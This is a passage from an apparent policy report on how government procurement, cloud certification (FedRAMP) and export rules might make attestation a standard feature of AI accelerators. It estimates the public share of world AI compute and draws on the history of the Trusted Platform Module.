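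Some effects would still reach private customers. A tool that updates firmware on both government and commercial machines is in scope because it could affect federal data, and the provider has little reason to run a worse tool for everyone else. Providers also save money by buying one server design for all regions. Private customers would therefore probably get chips that can attest, but nothing in the rule would make the provider turn attestation on for them. FedRAMP's encryption rule recommends validated encryption as the default for "agency tenants", meaning the government's own accounts, and doesn't mention other customers' accounts.

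Stricter rules also tend to have a narrower reach. Agencies with the most sensitive work have the strongest reasons to demand attestation, and the Defense Department already requires providers to separate such work from private customers at level 5. A control that applied only at level 5 would therefore govern machines that no private customer uses. A control in Class C would reach more providers, but FedRAMP only recommends validated encryption in that class and would probably treat attestation the same way.

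### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government has once written certification conditions with a much wider boundary. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended export controls on AI chips to most of the world and added controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models. A company could become a "validated end user", approved in advance to receive controlled chips for its data centres abroad. An earlier version of the scheme let such a company avoid a separate licence for each shipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Under the framework, approved companies could also get substantially more computing power. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed saw this as a way to make companies choose between American and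 Chinese suppliers.

The conditions, as BIS published them, went well beyond FedRAMP:

- The data centres had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High and nine named controls from NIST's catalogue. An assessor that had already certified a High cloud provider had to confirm this every year.
- The operator needed "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering", and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
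- Twice a year it had to report how many advanced chips it had at each facility, including chips it had lost, moved or resold.
- It had to keep controlled model weights on devices that no other organisation used.
- It had to track chips in transit and report theft or tampering within 30 days.

The rule on weights also limited how fast data could leave. If an interface could leak a whole model in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed channel, such as one that only answers queries. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second (six months is roughly 15.8 million seconds), which is many times slower than an ordinary office internet connection.

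These conditions applied regardless of whose data a machine handled, unlike FedRAMP's boundary. The security requirements covered the operator's data centres as a whole, and the chip count extended to its parent and subsidiary companies. According to Coalfire, an assessment firm, the validated user was the party that owned or operated the chips. An operator therefore could not satisfy the rule by setting up a small compliant area for one customer.

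The framework still did not require attestation. The nine extra controls did not include device attestation or boot verification, and an operator could have argued that seals, cameras and signed firmware were enough to "detect and defeat" tampering. But an operator that had to account for every chip twice a year would have found signed device identities useful. Petrie and colleagues saw this possibility. Their sketch of how stronger hardware guarantees might spread relies on demand for model security and American export controls.

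The export-control half of that argument soon weakened. BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to comply with its main security paragraphs. On 13 May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, so the security paragraphs never took effect in practice. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct. However, CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a reprint of the federal regulations, still included all the conditions on 26 August 2026.

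BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Framework, but no general scheme of the same kind seems to have followed. The administration has instead made arrangements with particular countries and companies. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Nvidia has also decided to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking tool, which serves some of the same purposes through terms of sale. A chipmaker can drop such terms at any time, but government rules can also be short-lived. The Diffusion Framework, for instance, lasted only four months.

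### What European schemes ask of hardware

European proposals are mostly about who controls a cloud service, and less about what can be verified through its chips. In 2020 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS. France and some other countries wanted its highest level to exclude providers subject to foreign law, which would have shut out American firms, but a 2024 draft dropped the exclusion. The drafts' requirements cover data centres, staff, encryption and suppliers, but do not appear to include attestation from accelerators.

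The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases, scores bidders on eight objectives and gives the largest weight, 20%, to the supply chain. That objective covers where physical components come from and which jurisdiction controls the firmware inside them. A GPU designed in California does badly on these criteria, even if it signs valid attestation reports.

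A bidder could even lose points for using attestation if the certificates and approved firmware values came from an American company's servers. An open-source design, like the one from Petrie and colleagues, would help. Without one, a control written for FedRAMP would be hard to apply in Europe, and a provider serving both markets would have to meet two sets of requirements for the same chip.

### The case against

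Opponents of a FedRAMP control can argue that few firms can meet it. Eyre, in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, warns that three companies dominate cloud computing and one dominates GPU design, so government contracts can strengthen firms that are already ahead. Certification has been a barrier for some time. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to relieve part of the backlog by letting some providers finish the process without a sponsor. Until the Class D pilot opens, a new GPU cloud seeking the highest class must use the Rev5 route, which normally requires an agency sponsor.

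An attestation control would add to this burden, perhaps more for the large cloud firms than for small ones. A small cloud company that buys Nvidia servers gets the reporting features with the hardware, while Amazon and Google would have to do new engineering before they could offer their own accelerators on the same terms. The control might therefore protect Nvidia more than the large cloud firms, and agencies would lose some of the competition that holds down Nvidia's prices. The fifth item in the draft gives rival chips some time, but if FedRAMP kept postponing the deadline, the effect would be the same as an unlimited waiver.

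On the other hand, Eyre also argues that if every bidder has to promise to follow a rule, competitors may adopt it as a standard so that they can bid later. He was writing about rules that stop cloud firms from favouring their own products, and those rules apply to a whole business. The argument is weaker for attestation, which is easier to confine to one region.

The control itself should slow the work only slightly, since the draft calls for reports, not encrypted processing. The provider would pay mainly for the software and staff that check, store and explain the reports. These costs are largely fixed, so a firm with little government business would have to recover them from few customers. It might seek a lower class instead, where the control would be optional.

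Delay is probably the most serious objection. Government regions already lag behind commercial ones. Subramanian, whose company sells software to government contractors, says that a new AI model can appear on Microsoft's commercial cloud within days but take months to reach AWS GovCloud. New hardware also has to go through a provider's change process before agencies can use it. If the control also required a validated signing key, the wait would be much longer, as it was for the H100's FIPS 140 certificate.

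For this reason, the draft requires a report but does not require that a laboratory has validated the key that signs it. An agency with more sensitive work could add that condition to its own contract. The Transportation Department does something similar for encryption. Its standard clause, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Validated Cryptography for Secure Communications*, leaves a blank for the contracting officer to enter the FIPS 140 level the contractor must meet.

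## How much of the accelerator market governments can command

A certification rule could cover a few hundred of a cloud firm's accelerators or all of them, depending on how the boundary of the certified service is drawn. Estimates of government demand vary for a similar reason. Public bodies own a small share of the world's accelerators and rent some more, mostly in cloud regions dedicated to government work. But the companies that run those regions own more than half of the world's accelerators. Whether governments count as large buyers depends on which of these groups a rule would cover.

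### What public bodies own

Most public estimates of the world's AI accelerator capacity come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which its *FAQ* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google held around 5 million, roughly 25% of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million.

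Epoch AI has no separate figure for governments. It uses chipmakers' revenue, analysts' reports and company disclosures to assign chips to the largest companies, and puts the rest in a category called "Other". That category includes the US national laboratories, along with dozens of smaller cloud firms and businesses that buy their own servers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts a machine as public if a government or university owns it, and as mixed if it has owners from both sectors or if a government provided more than a quarter of a private project's funding. The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the true public share is probably below 15%.

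A direct count gives a much lower figure. The operators of the largest public machines in the United States and Europe publish their accelerator counts, some of which appear rounded in the table.

| Machine | Public owner or programme | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US Energy Department, Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department, Livermore | about 44,500 AMD MI300A |
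| Frontier | US Energy Department, Oak Ridge | about 37,600 AMD MI250X |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 |
| Leonardo | EuroHPC, Italy | about 13,800 Nvidia A100 |
| LUMI | EuroHPC, Finland | about 11,900 AMD MI250X |
| Isambard-AI | UK AI Research Resource, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 |
| MareNostrum 5 | EuroHPC, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 |

These eight machines hold about 205,000 accelerators. Even if each accelerator counted as one H100, which overstates the older chips' performance, they would make up about 1% of the world's capacity. In October 2025 the Energy Department also announced Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would bring the public share to a little over 2% of the 2025 total.

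The count leaves out Chinese state machines, some classified systems, university clusters and the servers that agencies keep in their own buildings, so the real share is higher, though probably still below 10 percent.

Governments also influence a good deal of computing that they don't own. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, and Epoch AI puts these at around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of the machines in these projects, so a purchasing rule alone would not cover them. But a government that contributes land, electricity or loans could make attestation a condition of its help.

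### What agencies rent, and from whom

US agencies' IT budgets look large beside most public computing programmes. The White House requested $75.7 billion for civilian IT in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *Trump admin sets $75.7B topline civilian IT budget for 2027*. That is up from $67.9 billion in 2026 but only slightly more than the $75.1 billion of 2025. The Pentagon requested $66.1 billion for IT in 2026. The two requests total about $142 billion.

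Very little federal IT spending buys accelerators. Federal News Network's *White House asks for record $75.7B for civilian agency IT* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs wants $12.2 billion, a third of it for moving patients' health records to a new system. Budgets labelled "AI" are not a much better guide to accelerator spending. The Pentagon's request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

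Cloud budgets are a closer measure of government demand for accelerators, though the figures are old and poor. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing in the FY 2025 Federal IT Budget Request* (2024) counted $8.3 billion in civilian agencies' requests for cloud-related investment. It also described the spending figures agencies used to report as "wildly inconsistent" with GovWin IQ's own data on signed contracts. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028, or less than $2 billion a year.

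Suppose agencies spend $10 billion a year on cloud services and an H100 rents for $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. If they spent every dollar on GPUs, they could rent about 380,000, or about 2% of the world's capacity. Agencies spend most of their cloud money on storage, ordinary processors and software. If a tenth went on GPUs, the share would be 0.2%. Government regions may hold more accelerators than agencies rent, because providers keep spare capacity and also serve defence contractors there.

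This could change. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Epoch AI says that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so 1.3 gigawatts would supply about 650,000 chips rated at one kilowatt, close to the rating of a Blackwell GPU. That would be around 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the 2025 world total. The world total will be much larger by the time Amazon finishes, and Amazon may build less than the announced maximum. Even so, the plan suggests that government regions could soon hold more accelerators than all the public supercomputers in the table.

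The third group is certified providers' entire fleets. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A certification rule would not cover Meta, which has no cloud division. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 13% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Meta. Nvidia makes most but not all of the world's AI compute, so Meta probably owns about 10% of the total, leaving around 60% for the other four.

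| Group of machines | Share of world AI compute | Year | Basis | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by public bodies | 1–2% from the count, 15% at most | 2025 | Operators' chip counts; Pilz and colleagues | High. The count misses many machines, and the 15% reflects companies' secrecy |
| In US government cloud regions | 0.2–2% | Fiscal 2025 | Arithmetic from GovWin IQ and the Pentagon's contract ceiling | Very high. Providers don't publish chip counts for these regions |
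| Whole fleets of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | About 60% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, less an allowance for Meta | Moderate. Epoch AI infers ownership from revenue and analysts' estimates |

The 60% is only potentially captive, since a provider can usually keep most of its fleet outside a certificate. It includes the chips Google uses to train its own models and Amazon uses to run its retail business, and many of the chips in the 60% are outside the United States. Even if a rule covered a whole fleet, compliance would not always depend on an outside chipmaker. Google's own TPUs make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents and about a fifth of the world's AI compute, so Google itself would have to build whatever the rule required.

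The share is smaller when measured by Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, its five largest cloud customers, including Meta, accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and sales to other customers grew faster. Even the broadest American certification rule would therefore leave out nearly half of Nvidia's data-centre market, unless smaller cloud firms also sought certificates.

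Private spending is also growing quickly. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. That is about five times the combined federal IT requests. The comparison is inexact because, according to Epoch AI, a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to things like warehouses. Still, a government would have to increase its purchases very fast just to keep its current share.

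### What public programmes ask of their chips

The Energy Department is the most capable public buyer. Its laboratories have bought several generations of the world's fastest machines and employ people who can examine a chip's design. They also need attestation less than an agency that rents. The department's own contractors run its machines in guarded buildings, and El Capitan does classified work on nuclear weapons, so the laboratories don't have to worry much about an unknown technician at a cloud firm. They do have reason to require the NSA's delivery test.

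Such a requirement would have to wait for new machines, because the chips in Frontier and El Capitan are older than the MI400 series, for which AMD now advertises attestation. Discovery, the machine due to follow Frontier at Oak Ridge from 2028, will use an MI400-series chip. A laboratory could include the delivery test in the contract for a machine like this and get a working example of attestation on tens of thousands of accelerators.

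EuroHPC, the joint programme through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, can restrict which suppliers take part when security justifies it. Like the Commission's sovereignty scores, this restriction concerns who the supplier is, not what the chip can prove. EuroHPC usually shares the cost with the countries that host its machines, so a new hardware requirement would need support from several governments. The sums could become much larger, because the Commission wants to work with private partners to support up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced processors.

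The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on public machines, including Isambard-AI and the Dawn and Zenith systems in Cambridge. It is also turning to private clouds. In February 2026 DSIT, the government's science and technology department, published a notice seeking one supplier to manage subcontracts with a range of cloud providers. The managed services include security. An attestation clause would fit well in this contract because the supplier could collect reports from every cloud provider and pass them on in one format.

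The US National AI Research Resource differs from the others because it buys little itself. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since January 2024, and it mostly gives researchers time on machines that agencies and companies contribute. A strict hardware rule might lead some companies to contribute less. The pilot has a strand for research on sensitive data, called NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department. Attestation would be useful there, since a hospital that shares patient records does not control the machine that processes them.

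Public programmes could test attestation on real work and publish the results. Other buyers could then reuse the programmes' contract terms and software, which may matter more to the market than the number of chips the programmes use.

### Paying for a feature in advance

A small buyer can have more influence if it pays before the product exists. Adding a feature costs a chipmaker a lot in engineering at the start and a little for each chip afterwards. Even an order for 10,000 chips may not justify the engineering, but a contract that pays for it directly could.

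The Energy Department has done this for years with supercomputers. In 2017 its PathForward programme awarded $258 million over three years to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to pay at least 40% of the total cost, bringing the total to at least $430 million. They worked on obstacles to much faster machines, such as energy use and reliability, and the department bought the machines under separate contracts. In 2022 Frontier, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with AMD chips, became the first machine to pass a billion billion calculations a second in an official ranking.

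The cost-sharing rule is useful because a company will only put up 40% if it expects to sell the result to other customers. For governed accelerators, the department could pay several chipmakers to work out how to attest a whole rack, which Nertney and Gilson list as unsolved. A PathForward contract lasts three years, which is within CNAS's estimate of how long leading firms would need to harden such features against attack. The department would have to require the companies to publish the interface and offer the feature in commercial products, or it might pay for a special version that only its laboratories use.

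Britain is trying an advance purchase instead. In a November 2025 ministerial letter, the UK Government (2025) promised to act as a "first customer" for British AI hardware companies. It would commit up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, to buy high-performance AI chips for public supercomputers once the chips were sufficiently developed. The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million, for new chips designed for inference, and scheduled the award for summer 2026. Another £250 million is for other specialised hardware. Both sums come out of £750 million for a new AI Research Resource machine that will combine several kinds of chip. Its first phase is expected to start work in early 2028, according to UK Government documents on choosing its site.

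Under a development contract, the government pays for the work even if it fails, whereas under an advance commitment it pays only for chips that meet its conditions. The company has to raise the money to design those chips, but the promised order makes this easier because investors can see a first customer. If the conditions included a hardware key and signed firmware reports, the government could get attestation without paying separately for the research.

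The published description of the British commitment includes no such condition. The plan has a separate £18 million programme for research on hardware security, in areas such as memory, where flaws let attackers read or overwrite data. Linking the two would be fairly easy, because a start-up still designing its first chip can add a security processor with less work than a company with several products on sale. The government would have to set the condition early, though, because a chip due to run in a supercomputer in early 2028 must be close to a final design.

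The sums are also small. At £25,000 a chip, £150 million would buy 6,000, about as many as Isambard-AI has. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* names Fractile and OLIX as firms that could benefit. By November 2026 Fractile had closed a funding round of over £500 million, with money from private investors and two public ones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The government might now have more influence as a shareholder in such a company than as its first customer.

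### The military market for integrated circuits

Government purchases shaped the chip industry in the past, when they made up a far larger share of the market. In the early 1960s, companies began selling integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon. John Tilton's history of the industry, *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), gives the standard figures for American production.

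| Year | Value of production | Average price | Share bought for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

The early buyers of integrated circuits included the designers of the Minuteman II missile and of the Apollo guidance computer in the civilian space programme. They needed small, light and reliable electronics and could pay $50 for a circuit when makers of office computers could not. Their orders let companies build factories and learn to waste fewer chips, which brought the price down until civilian customers wanted the circuits too. Over six years, defence spending on the circuits rose from $4 million to about $115 million, while civilian spending rose from nothing to nearly $200 million.

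The government did not need a rule to achieve this, because civilian buyers also wanted small, reliable circuits and were only waiting for a lower price. Attestation, by contrast, already costs private customers little, so large government orders can't make it much cheaper, and some customers may not want it at any price. The precedent fits physical tamper protection better, because it is still expensive and banks or AI developers might buy it if it became cheap.

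CNAS's *Rewire* (2022) credits military purchases with driving the commercial use of new chip technology, but argues that government played only a supporting role and that the main innovations and firms came from the private sector. It also finds that successful policies in other countries generally pushed chip companies to sell abroad. A governed accelerator that foreign buyers refused would go against that lesson.

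By 1980 the military's share of the chip market had fallen to roughly a tenth. The Pentagon then spent around $1 billion over a decade on VHSIC, a programme to develop fast chips for weapons. It had modest effects on the commercial industry, which was already advancing quickly to serve its own customers. Public bodies now seem to have an even smaller share of the accelerator market than the Pentagon had of the chip market in 1980.

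### China's order to state-funded data centres

China is a recent example of a government with a much larger share of the market. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether the order covered the whole country.

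The order was broad because it covered projects that had received "any state funds". Reuters' review of tenders found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have had some. The government could therefore set terms for data centres that private companies own and run. In one north-western province, a private technology firm had to suspend a project that was going to use Nvidia chips. The proposed American ban on certain Chinese chips, by contrast, exempts equipment that agencies already have.

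Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen steeply since then. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 and had 28%.

But Nvidia's share began to fall before the order. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia had about 64% of the market in the first half of 2025. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives IDC's figure for the whole of 2025 as 55%, which implies about 47% in the second half. Most of that half had passed before Reuters reported the order. Nvidia therefore lost about 17 percentage points between the two halves of 2025 and another 13 after that. These are rough calculations that combine two IDC reports,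 but they don't suggest that the order suddenly changed the market.

American export controls and China's own earlier pressure were already pushing in the same direction. Beijing had discouraged large technology firms from buying Nvidia's chips and required companies to seek approval to import those that Washington allowed. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have 30–35% of the Chinese market in 2026 if it could sell its H200 there, and about 8% if it could not, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Either government could block those sales, so the gap of more than 20 points doesn't measure the effect of American controls alone.

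Other estimates of Nvidia's position differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, another research firm, that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of the market in 2026. It adds that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's 678,000. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Estimates of Huawei's share also depend on whether a source measures revenue or counts chips. Bernstein gave Huawei 40% of sales by value in 2025, while IDC's count of chips for the same year gave it about 20%.

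Whatever its cause, the shift to domestic chips has spread beyond state-funded data centres. A Bloomberg survey, summarised in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, found that executives expected domestic chips to rise from 30% to 46% of their accelerator budgets within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei based its forecast on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek also adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and software before release, and cloud firms offered it within hours. Developers had avoided domestic chips largely because they were used to Nvidia's software, so having a popular model that ran well on Huawei's chips gave private firms their own reason to buy them.

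Switching to domestic chips has left Chinese buyers with higher prices and short supply. The price of Huawei's main chip rose about 20% as orders came in, and its supplier SMIC was struggling to make enough of them. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship about 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, only about 13% of the world market, partly because of low yields. A requirement for governed chips would burden buyers much less, since they could keep using Nvidia's hardware and software.

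Other governments could, like China, attach conditions to funding instead of purchases. Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres, have £28 billion of confirmed private investment, according to the UK Government. That is nearly 190 times the £150 million it has set aside for new chips. If the government required attestable accelerators in return for help in these zones, the requirement would cover many more machines than the government could buy itself, although companies could build their data centres in another country instead.

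## How a government requirement becomes a standard feature

Public bodies probably buy or rent only a few per cent of the world's accelerators. A chipmaker that wants this business has to build whatever the purchasing rules require into those chips, then decide whether to sell the same chip to everyone else. The rules change the wider market only if the chipmaker does so, and that decision depends largely on which option is more profitable.

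### One version or two

Suppose a chipmaker sells *Q* accelerators a year, and governments can command a share *s* of them. Three other quantities matter:

- *c* is what the feature adds to the cost of each chip.
- *r* is the profit the chipmaker loses on its other chips, averaged over all of them, because some private buyers dislike the feature and go elsewhere.
- *K* is the yearly cost of keeping a second version on sale without the feature.

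A chipmaker with one version pays *c* on every chip whose buyer never asked for the feature, and loses *r* on each of those chips as well. With two versions it pays *K* instead. The government's own chips carry the feature in both cases, so their cost cancels out. One version for everyone is cheaper when

*K* > (1 − *s*) × *Q* × (*c* + *r*)

The figures here are illustrative because no chipmaker publishes real ones. Suppose *Q* is 5 million, *s* is 3%, *c* is $10 and *K* is $100 million. Private buyers then take 4.85 million chips. If none of them minds the feature, *r* is zero and the right side is $48.5 million. That is less than *K*, so the chipmaker puts the feature in every chip.

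Suppose 0.25% of private buyers leave because of it, and the chipmaker earns $20,000 on each chip. The average loss *r* is then $50 and the right side rises to $291 million, so the chipmaker is better off with two versions. Two versions become the better choice once *r* exceeds about $10.60, or roughly 2,600 lost sales out of 4.85 million. The chipmaker could lose that many sales if a single cloud firm placed its next order with a rival.

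The captive share has little effect on this choice. Tripling it to 9% lowers the $291 million only to $273 million, and governments would have to account for two thirds of all sales before one version became cheaper again. The captive share does determine whether the chipmaker complies at all. Refusing would cost it the profit on 150,000 chips, or $3 billion a year, which is far more than the cost of a second version. A modest share of the market can therefore be enough to get a feature built but far too small to make it standard.

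The kind of feature matters more, because it determines *K*. A second hardware version needs its own design work, testing and stock, and the chipmaker has to guess months ahead how many of each version to order. A second software version costs much less, which helps explain why many vendors keep a separate FIPS build for government customers. Chipmakers will pay for separate hardware if the market is large enough. When American export rules barred Nvidia's best chips from China, the company designed slower ones for that market, such as the H20.

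The loss *r* may be negative for attestation, which some private customers want and Nvidia has already added. It is probably positive for location checks and operating licences.

### Shipping the feature switched off

A cheaper option than either of these is for the chipmaker to fit the feature to every chip, ship it switched off, and let government buyers turn it on. The chipmaker still pays *c* on every chip, plus, say, $5 million a year to maintain the setting, but it loses only the buyers who distrust the feature even when it is off.

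The table compares the options using the same illustrative figures. Each amount is the extra yearly cost compared with fitting the feature to government chips alone.

| Private buyers' reaction | One version, switched on | Two versions | One version, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | $48.5 million | $100 million | $53.5 million |
| 0.25% leave if it is on, 0.025% if it is off | $291 million | $100 million | $77.8 million |
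| 0.25% leave if it is on, 0.2% if it is off | $291 million | $100 million | $247.5 million |

A dormant feature is the best option in the middle row, where buyers care about what the chip does but not much about what it could do. The Chinese officials who warned Nvidia about "potential backdoors" were worried about what a chip could do, so customers who share that concern belong in the bottom row.

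If chipmakers choose the dormant version, the feature becomes a default only in the sense that every chip has it, and hardly anyone uses it. A government may still be content with that, because it gets what it needs for its own machines and could later make use of the feature in chips already installed elsewhere.

### The Trusted Platform Module

The TPM is a good test of this reasoning, because the US military started demanding it in ordinary computers 20 years ago. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium formed in 2003, develops the specification. The group had 141 members by the summer of 2006.

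In March 2006 the US Army bought Dell and Gateway laptops that contained a TPM. By July it was about to require one in all its new computers, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs*. The Army had little software to use with the chips. Ed Velez, an Army technology chief, told Nextgov that the Army was "pre-positioned with the hardware". He thought the rest of the military might follow if the Army succeeded.

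The Department of Defense followed a year later with a July 2007 memo, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*. Most of the memo concerns encrypting laptops and thumb drives, but its fourth paragraph required every new computer, from servers to handheld organisers, to include a TPM of version 1.2 or higher "where such technology is available". An office that bought a computer without a TPM when one with a TPM was available had to justify the purchase in writing. The department said it was acting in "anticipation of emerging encryption product capabilities".

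One of those products already existed. Microsoft's Windows Vista came with BitLocker, which encrypts a disk and can lock the key inside the TPM. But the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), issued the following March, stated that BitLocker did not yet have FIPS 140-2 validation and that staff should not use it for unreleased data. The department was therefore buying a security chip in every computer while barring the most obvious software for it.

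A 2014 Pentagon instruction repeated the requirement for TPM version 1.2 or later. Microsoft went further from July 2016, requiring manufacturers of new Windows 10 models to include version 2.0 and ship it switched on. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0 to install.

| Date | Who set the rule | Who had to follow it | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | US Army | Army buyers | Fitted |
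| 2007 | Defense Department | All Pentagon buyers, with written exceptions | Fitted |
| 2014 | Defense Department | All Pentagon buyers | Fitted, with some uses required by separate security guides |
| 2016 | Microsoft | Makers of new Windows 10 models | Fitted and switched on |
| 2021 | Microsoft | Anyone installing Windows 11 | Relied on |

### How much the Pentagon's order caused

The dates don't support the idea that the Pentagon made the TPM, a security chip, a standard feature. Route Fifty's August 2007 article *Presumed sensitive* described the TPM as already "built into virtually all computers shipped to corporate and government customers". The Pentagon's memo was about a month old by then, which was too little time for manufacturers to redesign their computers.

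The same article quotes Brian Berger of Wave Systems, who estimated that the industry had sold 50 million computers with TPMs and that their price already included the chip. Wave sold software for managing TPMs, so Berger had an incentive to make them sound common. But the Pentagon, which had no such incentive, said in its 2008 answers that the TPM was in most cases standard on new equipment. The research firm IDC had forecast in 2006 that 80% of laptops would have one by 2009.

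The military could have influenced manufacturers before it issued the memo. They knew in 2006 that the Army wanted TPMs and could guess that the rest of the department would too. But the Army began by buying laptops that Dell and Gateway already sold. Other customers were also asking for TPMs, including large companies that wanted to protect stolen laptops, and Microsoft was about to release an operating system that could use the chip. The military was probably one of several customers creating demand for TPMs, and not the decisive one.

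Apple's computers suggest that the mandate alone could not make every manufacturer include a TPM. In December 2007 a federal employee wrote to an Apple mailing list because his security staff had blocked his order for a MacBook Pro until he could prove that it had a TPM. He had read that Apple dropped the chip after October 2006. Apple did not go back to the TPM, and later built its own security processor. Only a tiny share of Apple's sales went to buyers bound by the mandate, and the memo gave offices that badly wanted a Mac a way to justify buying one. This is a single case and the poster was unsure of his facts, but it is what one would expect when a government rule conflicts with a manufacturer's other plans.

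The formula fits the PC makers that did adopt the chip. A TPM added little to the price of a computer, and few private buyers noticed it, so both *c* and *r* were small. A second motherboard for each model would have cost far more. Once any important customer wanted the chip, it made sense to put it in the whole business range. But we can't tell from the formula which customer asked first, so the TPM's history is weak evidence that government orders create standard features.

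Almost every PC maker needs Windows, so when Microsoft sets a rule for Windows computers, the captive share is close to 100%. With *s* at 95% and the other figures unchanged, the right side of the formula falls from $291 million to $15 million, and hardly any manufacturer would keep a second version. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) credits both government orders and operating-system vendors for the spread of TPMs, though only the vendors could turn the chip on for everyone.

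### Fitted and unused

Nobody seems to have counted how many TPMs went unused, but the number must have been large in the early years. When Berger gave his estimate of 50 million, Vista had been on sale for less than a year, and only Vista's Enterprise and Ultimate editions included BitLocker. Most of those computers presumably ran Windows XP, which had no built-in use for the chip. Some companies did use it with separate software, perhaps bought from Wave.

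Schroeder (2007), in *Re*, raised this problem at the time, asking the federal employee whose MacBook order was stuck, "Of what value is a TPM module if it isn't used?"

The Pentagon has since found some uses for TPMs. Its security guides, which set the configuration for each type of system, now require centrally managed computers to use TPMs to protect login credentials. The guides also require many devices to encrypt stored data, and an office can meet that requirement by using the TPM with BitLocker or its Linux equivalents. However, NSA considered whether an office that had bought TPMs but found no use for them had met the 2014 instruction. It answered that the department requires only the purchase, in the cases that the guides specify.

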